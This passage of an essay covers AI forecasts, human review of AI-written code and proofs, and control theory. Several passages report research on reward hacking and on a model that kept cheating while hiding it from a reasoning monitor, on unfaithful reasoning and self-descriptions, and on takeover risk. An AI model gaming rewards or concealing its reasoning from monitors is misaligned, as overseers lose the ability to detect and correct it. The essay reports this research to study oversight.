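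His argument assumes that builders can give a machine the values they intend, and he wrote that failure would take a serious mistake. This assumption now looks like the weakest step. Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He adds that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If he is right, a list of the creators' values would be a poor guide to what the machine does.

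Hanson criticized Vinge's comparison of people to goldfish. He argued that goldfish cannot understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can reason about any mind that someone can describe to them. Groups of people also understand and manage systems that no single member could. He expected foresight to fade gradually the further ahead people look, as it always has.

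In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated what would count as understanding. Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people in the few respects that matter to them. A butterfly flees from large animals, including people, some of whom would have tried to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside humans without knowing what humans think. In the same way, people might predict some of what a superior mind does while missing nearly all of its reasons. The analogy offers limited comfort, because insects acquired their rules over millions of generations in which those with bad rules died, and the rules don't help against a new pesticide.

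Vinge replied only that progress would become harder to understand. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge's concept of the singularity now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

Outcomes and constraints can sometimes be predicted even when details cannot. A beginner facing Deep Blue can expect to lose, which is enough to decide whether to play but not to block a particular attack. Similarly, an engineer who has no idea what a superhuman machine will design can still say that its computers need electricity and that its signals cannot travel faster than light. A regulator could base a rule on the need for electricity, but could not write one against a specific trick that nobody has thought of yet.

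### The record of tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on long-term risks between June and October 2022. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. Participants first made forecasts alone and then debated them in teams. The institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

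In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had come due. One was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores there in July 2025, while the typical superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030. The other three AI questions were about standard tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading long texts (QuALITY).

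| What happened by mid-2025 | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Top score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Top score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster AI progress makes all four results more likely, so the table shows something closer to one large mistake than four. The superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of the combination only if the results were independent. Both groups underestimated the chances. The experts did better on every question but still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Accuracy on the questions already resolved also showed no clear relation to how much long-term danger people saw in AI, so a good short-term record does little to identify who is right about that danger.

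The institute now surveys a standing panel, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

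On Metaculus, volunteers' predicted date for general AI moved more than two years later even as the best models improved. The consensus date that Kurzweil cited had fallen as low as 2026, but in July 2026 the site's closest matching question, on "weakly general AI", had a forecast of August 2028. Over the same period, the task horizon of the best models (the length of tasks they can complete) grew from minutes to many hours.

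The wording of the question may explain part of this. It requires a single system to pass a particular form of Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The answer depends on the hardest of these tasks and on whether anyone runs the tests. The forecast date can therefore move later even if the capabilities that matter to a regulator arrive early.

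### The revisions of autumn 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts often enough for outsiders to see how its views change. In 2021 its best-known member, Kokotajlo, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges that the scenario could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. He is not an independent judge, because he helped write the group's next scenario, *AI 2027*.

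The group graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, with mixed results. According to figures quoted in a comment thread at Second Thoughts, events had moved at 65% of the predicted pace overall, but AI had sped up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the forecast and later overtook it.

AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved both earlier and later during this period. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them.

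Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's published estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. The new figure put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

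Other specialists had also expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

All the authors of the update now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They reached the first date by several routes:

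| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
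| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so one mistake there could move several rows at once. The last row is also doubtful because its model had treated the 1.7 figure as very unlikely, so the surviving runs are outliers from a model that had just failed. Also requiring a match with a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the date later. The authors looked for the reason their model had been wrong but could not reach a firm conclusion.

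Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the most important input. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the shortest forecasts remain outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

The shortest forecasts assume that AI's acceleration of AI research will compound. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether the acceleration will compound.

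Christiano, who also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke for himself, gave his estimates the same month in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if development does not slow. He thought the risk of AI systems taking control from people in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without slowing down for precautions. In his lectures, he called the risk high over the next three years, and roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

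According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he had changed his mind because of how well AI performed on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of the reports from Anthropic and METR. He also said that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress.

BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's claim that AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than people had made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning progressed the same way, but acknowledged that it is messier and depends more on computing power. That difference is important because a computer can check a formal proof immediately, while testing a new way of training a model requires a training run.

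Christiano also saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. But as the resistive term shows, there can be very little evidence of a limit until shortly before growth reaches it. He acknowledged that no quantitative model or set of comparable past events could supply his figures, and that any number was someone's subjective opinion.

### Why forecasters disagree

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
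|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median of 2050 |

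Some of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. A machine could take over AI research years before any machine outperformed top professionals in every desk job. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Two people who expect the same events at the same times can therefore give dates ten years apart.

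Erdil and Kokotajlo put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years at roughly 15% and 50%, respectively. This single outcome will not prove much about whose estimate was better. An observer who starts out trusting them equally should put about 77% of her trust in Kokotajlo if the singularity happens in that time, and about 63% in Erdil if it doesn't.

If AI could not be modelled at all, careful forecasters would miss in both directions and nobody would do consistently better. In the 2022 tournament, they missed in the same direction, and the experts beat the superforecasters on all four AI questions. That points to a mistake that forecasters could have corrected. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction on the speed-up of research, at least until November.

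Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers a reason why the same person might underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical effect. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. He reports that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company has not released comparable detail.

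Revisions can also show whether forecasts are biased. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it today, so well-judged forecasts shift in both directions. The AI Futures Project's dates moved both ways, which looks more like a response to noisy evidence than a fixed bias. Mowshowitz is harsher about the November revisions as a whole. He thinks many people were making changes they should have made earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months.

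Simple trend lines have sometimes done better than experts. Extending Epoch AI's slope of 15 points a year from GPT-5's score on the capabilities index gives 166 for September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The test is not quite fair, because Epoch estimated the slope from data up to December 2025, but the line held for the nine months after that.

Task horizons also kept rising roughly exponentially, but forecasts depended on the doubling time chosen. Starting from one hour in February 2025, the seven-month doubling time from the whole history implies a little over three hours a year later, while the more recent 89-day doubling time implies about seventeen. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours, much closer to the forecast based on the recent trend.

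These successes cover about a year, and both trends measure performance on tests. From them, a regulator can reasonably expect a certain benchmark score next year, but has much weaker grounds for predicting what companies will do with the model, and almost none for predicting whether the trend will survive a change in who does the research. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case events move more slowly.

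## Whether people can still understand and check the results

Understanding a system is different from being able to forecast it. Anaesthetists can predict how most patients will respond to a given dose, although researchers still do not fully know how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Edward Lorenz knew every equation in his weather simulation but could not forecast its behaviour far ahead.

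People can rely on a system they do not understand as long as it keeps behaving as it did before, but they cannot work out from its past behaviour alone how it will respond when conditions change. To work out whether a bridge will carry heavier lorries, an engineer needs to know why it stands, not only that it has never fallen. People who lack that understanding may still be able to check each result, provided that they can check as fast as AI systems now produce code and mathematics.

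### Three levels of understanding

| Level | Example | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One person understands the whole | A bicycle | A mechanic can find the fault alone |
| A group understands it between them | An airliner | Specialists can find the fault once they know whose part it is in |
| Nobody understands it, but people can check the output | A program that a computer evolved | A check shows that the output is wrong, but not why |

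The computer scientist Danny Hillis described evolved sorting programs in *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998). His computer generated random programs, kept those that came closest to sorting a list of numbers, recombined them and repeated the process over many generations. The final programs sorted well, but when Hillis studied their instructions, he could find no explanation of how they worked that was simpler than the instructions themselves, although anyone can check that a list is sorted by reading down it once.

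Most modern technology depends on group understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes it as the standard for AI laboratories, where research is too collaborative for one person to answer for everything. For every key aspect of a piece of work, at least one of the people responsible would have to understand it.

A group checking a complex result also needs to know how the parts of that result fit together. When mathematicians set out to translate the prime number theorem into a form that a computer can check, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University designed a "blueprint", a map of every statement in the proof and how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend could then each take on one statement.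 Few technologies come with such a map. Ten parts have 45 possible pairwise interactions and a thousand parts have 499,500, so a team can have an expert on every part but nobody who has considered most of the connections.

Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, argued in *Overcomplicated* (2016) that even the builders of many technologies no longer fully understood them. Engineers add to old systems instead of replacing them, connect them to other systems, and write special rules for rare cases. He recommended studying such systems as a naturalist studies wildlife, by collecting their failures and tinkering with them. In an essay that year, Hillis called this condition "the Entanglement". In his account, the Enlightenment taught people to understand things by taking them apart, but people now build by joining parts they only partly understand, and the results behave more like ecosystems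 than machines.

Both men were writing years before today's language models, so systems that no single person understands are not new, and their existence alone is not proof that a singularity is under way. It would be a more serious change if groups of people could no longer understand a system together, or if people could no longer check its results.

### The review queue

People can fall behind in checking AI output even if no single item is too hard for them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that its volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

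Suppose a team's reviewers can check 120 changes to a program each week. If 100 changes arrive each week, the reviewers keep up. If 200 arrive, 80 go unchecked each week, and after a year the backlog is 4,160 changes. The newest change will then wait about 35 weeks to be checked. The backlog grows without limit as long as changes arrive faster than the reviewers can check them.

Delays begin earlier than this. In the standard textbook queue, where items arrive at random and review times vary, the average time an item spends waiting and under review is 1/(capacity − arrivals).

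| Changes arriving per week | Share of capacity | Average time to get through review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 118 | 98% | 20 hours |
| 200 | 167% | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 80 a week |

If output grows exponentially, hiring more reviewers only delays a backlog by a fixed time. Suppose 100 items arrive each week and that number doubles every year. A team that can review 120 a week will fall behind after about three months, and doubling the number of reviewers at the start delays this by one year. The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

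When a team produces too many changes to check them all, the usual solution is to check a random sample, which works much better for common faults than for rare and disastrous ones. If 5% of all changes are faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty change, however many thousands the team has produced. But if one change in 10,000 could bring down the whole system, a sample of that size would include it less than 1% of the time.

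### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed evidence on this queue comes from a software company that set out to double its output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026, through 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached that target in the tenth month.

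| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number that drew a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more in total, but output grew faster.

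He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. Developers also did not have to fix their own AI-written changes unusually often. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out a slow one. Reverts miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and a steady merge rate is weaker evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. He and colleagues also did not have the company's records of defects and outages.

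The review queue stopped growing because the company let more changes bypass it. Among merged changes that received a written human review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The same figure for all merged changes peaked near 66 hours and then fell because more of them skipped that kind of review. The queue can therefore be short while the amount of code that no person has examined grows.

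This was one company with unlimited AI budgets and strong encouragement to use them. Results from open-source projects are mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the median project, almost all merged changes had been reviewed, whether people or AI agents had written them. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes written by people and AI together closed without an explicit review. The first result gives each project equal weight, so a few large projects that skip review would barely affect it.

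Some staff at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". As a remedy, they propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If those people cannot, work on that piece would stop until they can. The audits would cover only a sample of the research, so they could miss rare faults, but the prospect of being audited might make researchers read more carefully.

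### Mathematics that nobody has read

Mathematicians faced the same problem within a few months. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and warned that those without a computer-checked proof could contain errors. If a referee needed a month for each, reading them all would take about 60 years.

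Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes complaints at a Royal Society meeting in late October that AI companies had flooded mathematics with papers that people can barely understand. OpenAI also claimed a result on another Millennium problem, in Yang–Mills theory, a branch of mathematical physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. That conflicts with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which holds that mathematical arguments should be open to independent verification.

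The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its estimated value. He published a short note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person working full-time would need about 24 years to read the code.

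The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct the next day. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account of the checks. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. On 22 November, Lean's own checker was still checking the full exported proof, but the completed checks had found no errors. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

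The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, notes in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the institute wrote those rules before modern AI.

### What a proof checker establishes

Proof checkers are the best answer to the worry about results nobody has read, because they let people trust a conclusion without following the argument. In Lean, a proof goes from a few axioms to its conclusion in small steps, and a short program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People need to trust the kernel but not the proof's author, who could be a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI model.

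The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The same mistake is unlikely to appear in all of them, though a flaw in the underlying logic they share would affect every one.

A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms in use. This leaves three gaps, which noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists:

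- The author may have added an axiom that assumes what the proof was supposed to show.
- The author may have used a shortcut, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which marks a missing step and lets the rest proceed.
- The formal statement may not mean what people think it means.

Software can detect the first two, but the last needs human judgement. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and no checker will detect the omission.

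A deceptive author can exploit such gaps. In a Lean community discussion (December 2025), one user recalled that when someone proposed a blockchain system for verified proofs, others immediately found many ways to cheat it. Participants therefore wanted an agreed way to specify a target theorem before anyone claimed to have proved it.

David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already put a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis into Mathlib, as they report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to fit the proof. The statement is only a few lines long. It says that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is 1/2, except at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the true function has no value but Mathlib has to assign one.

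Specialists can read those few lines and the definitions behind them, but not 17 million. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves the same statement. This answers the main reservation of James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that before the checks were complete, he put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99%, but cautioned that it still had to be shown to prove the intended hypothesis.

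A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument in an accompanying English paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false argument, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof was valid even though the English argument was wrong.

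They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. At one point the paper claims that controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough to get a certain bound, while the closest result in the code needs five. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different route. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but nobody has verified the argument that mathematicians read in the paper.

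Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can translate every mathematical text faithfully. That result covers all possible texts, including ambiguous ones, but specialists can still agree on what one short statement means. Such agreement is much harder outside mathematics. There is no agreed short definition of a sound bank or a safe AI model, and most of the systems people depend on have no formal statement for a checker to test.

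### From a checked proof to an understood one

Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth if no person has read it in full. Maynard was "super excited" about the Riemann result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understands it. That includes Alpöge, who says Claude far outpaced him near the end. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand.

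How much mathematicians lose by not understanding the proof depends on why they wanted one. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a verified proof establishes them even if nobody can follow it. But mathematicians also hoped that a proof would supply methods for other problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes Terence Tao of UCLA, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The proof may contain both, but it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet.

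A proof can be long and still be understandable. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones, and mathematicians call the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). If the factor here were 1,000, a human version would have 17,000 lines, or a few hundred pages, but nobody knows the real factor. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly, perhaps immediately, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

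People already understand at least one of the autumn's results. In October OpenAI released a proof that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows at most roughly as n^2.25, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. Bauschard (2026) notes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it to more general number systems. People can therefore come to understand a result within weeks of its verification, but experts can do this for only a few results at a time. They will presumably start with the most famous, and most of the 722 manuscripts may wait much longer.

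### Reading a model's reasoning

Where no formal check exists, people can try to judge an AI model by reading its reasoning. Reasoning models often write their intermediate steps in ordinary language, so a reader may spot a mistake or a plan to cheat. This works only if the written steps reflect how the model produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals why it chose its answer. The researchers put hints about the answer into test questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer but not the reason the model chose it.

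Penalizing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make its cheating harder to detect. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, researchers used a second model to monitor the reasoning of a model in training, and the monitor caught it cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers trained the model to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who want honest reasoning may therefore have to leave it uncorrected during training, even when they dislike it.

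Written reasoning also adds to the review queue. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who goes by the pseudonym roon, as saying that staff had to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra to read the first copy's output. Using a second copy removes the delay, but it helps only as far as people can trust that copy, which may share the first one's blind spots.

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on what a model writes by examining the calculations inside it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model falsely said it had used the standard school method of carrying the 1.

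Such work lets people independently check a model's account of itself, but it covers very little. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of the mechanism. Later methods may do better, though models have also become much more capable.

The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would require researchers to thoroughly understand their work's design and how their code behaves, but to know only as much as the rest of the industry about the root causes of a model's behaviour. A team that could explain exactly how it trained a model could therefore pass without being able to explain why the model acts as it does, as long as the rest of the industry couldn't explain it either.

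## What control theory requires of a regulator

People who can forecast a system and check its results may still be unable to keep it within limits. In control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with regulation, a regulator can be a thermostat, an airport control tower or a public agency. To keep a system within limits, a regulator needs a model that links each situation to a suitable action, enough different actions to choose from, and enough speed to act before the situation has changed too much.

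### A model of the system

The best-known argument for the model comes from the engineer Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), they argued that building a model is a necessary part of regulation.

At an airport, for example, the system consists of the aircraft, their positions and their fuel. Snow, mechanical emergencies and changes in demand disturb it, and the control tower responds. The state of the system and the tower's response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes vary, and is zero when the outcome is always the same.

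They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Take a heating controller that has several possible responses to cold weather:

1. Suppose that in cold weather some of its responses leave the room at 20°C and others at 18°C, and that over the year the room is at 20°C for 80% of the time and at 18°C for 20%. The entropy is about 0.72 bits.
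2. If the controller uses the 18°C responses less often, so that the split becomes 90% to 10%, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. The original controller was therefore not optimal.
3. In an optimal controller, then, every response it uses in cold weather must lead to the same temperature.
4. If several responses do equally well, the controller can keep one and drop the rest without changing the result. After the same step for every kind of weather, each state has exactly one response.

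The result is a mapping from states to responses, which Conant and Ashby call a model. Each kind of weather corresponds to one action by the controller, although several kinds may share the same action.

This is a weaker claim than the one in their paper's title. Suppose a gas heater and an electric one would each warm a room to 20°C. A controller that tosses a coin to choose between them regulates just as well, but its actions do not follow from the weather alone. Conant and Ashby acknowledged such cases and called these regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that the proof fails even on its own terms because it covers only some good regulators. They also point to robots and simulated creatures that perform tasks with no apparent internal model.

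The theorem has two further gaps. First, a mapping can send every state to the same response. If one fixed setting kept the room at 20°C in all weather, that setting would count as a "model" of the weather while containing no information about it. Second, low entropy means only that the outcome is constant, so a controller that held the room at 40°C all year would be optimal by this measure.

Virgo and colleagues offer a replacement. They define a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its surroundings within a chosen set of states indefinitely, given a suitable starting point. For example, a thermostat might hold a room between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as new information arrives. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the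 machine. The replacement covers more cases than the original because it sets a weaker standard for what counts as a model.

The internal model principle in control engineering, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) compares with the 1970 theorem, is a stronger result for a narrower case. Under this principle, a controller can cancel a whole class of disturbances perfectly only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. For example, if a car's cruise control opens the throttle only in proportion to the shortfall in speed, the car settles a little below the chosen speed on a long hill, because with no shortfall there would be no extra throttle. Engineers fix this by making the controller add up the shortfall over time. The running total rises until the car is back at the chosen speed and then stays constant, as the slope does, so it acts as a very simple model of a steady hill.

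The most useful part of the 1970 paper for a changing society is a remark at the end of the proof that the theorem applies only while the system's statistics are roughly constant. When those statistics change, the best mapping changes too, so any model of a changing system eventually goes out of date.

### Enough responses

A correct model doesn't help a regulator that lacks the response the model calls for. Ashby's law of requisite variety states how many responses a regulator needs. Suppose a photographer meets 1,024 combinations of light and distance, has a camera with 64 settings, and wants every picture to be equally bright and sharp. If each combination gives a different picture at any one setting, the photographer needs a different setting for each combination, so 64 settings are too few.

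Spread over 64 settings, 1,024 combinations come to an average of 16 per setting, so the photographer must use at least one setting for 16 or more of them. Those combinations all give different pictures. However well she chooses, at least 16 different results remain:

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

In bits, which count doublings, the disturbances have a variety of 10 and the responses a variety of 6, so at least 4 bits of variation, or 16 outcomes, get through. The photographer would need 1,024 settings to get the same picture every time. If the number of disturbances doubles and the camera stays the same, the minimum rises to 32 outcomes.

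This requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because a regulator can combine its powers. An agency with six independent powers, each of which it can use or not use, has 2^6 = 64 possible responses, and one with ten has 1,024. A regulator can also reduce the number of disturbances, as air-traffic controllers do when they assign aircraft to fixed routes.

The law also assumes that different disturbances need different responses. A fire door closes the same way whether the fire began in a bin or a fuse box. When one action works against many causes, a regulator with few responses can handle many disturbances.

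A regulator needs enough possible responses, but it must also be able to choose the right one. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* therefore treats Conant and Ashby's claim as a stronger version of requisite variety, in which a regulator needs both enough variety and a model of the system to guide its choice. An agency that gains four new powers has sixteen times as many combinations of powers to choose from, so it depends more heavily on its model.

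### Enough speed

Even the right response fails if it comes too late. Consider a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat and runs faster when it is hotter. If the temperature drifts above its target, the reaction speeds up and the drift grows. If it drifts below, the reaction slows and the reactor cools further. A controller adjusts the cooling in proportion to the error, but the adjustment takes effect only after a delay. The equation is:

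dx/dt = a × x(t) − k × x(t − τ)

- x is how far the temperature is from its target.
- a is the rate at which the error grows if nobody corrects it.
- k is the strength of the correction.
- τ is the delay, so x(t − τ) is the error as it was when the controller last had the chance to influence the present.

The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must exceed a. But if k is too large, the controller overshoots. It keeps cooling in response to old, high readings after the temperature has already come down, then heats in response to old, low readings, and the swings get bigger. A workable k has to lie between these two limits, and the limits move closer together as the delay grows. The point where they meet follows in four steps:

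1. Try a solution of the form e^(st), which gives s = a − k × e^(−sτ).
2. At the upper limit for k, the temperature swings steadily without growing or shrinking, so s = iω, where ω is the speed of the swing. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives a = k × cos(ωτ) and ω = k × sin(ωτ).
3. Divide the second equation by the first and rearrange, which gives tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(aτ).
4. Between 0 and 90 degrees, the tangent of an angle is always larger than the angle itself (in radians). The left side is therefore greater than 1, and the equation has a solution there only if aτ is less than 1.

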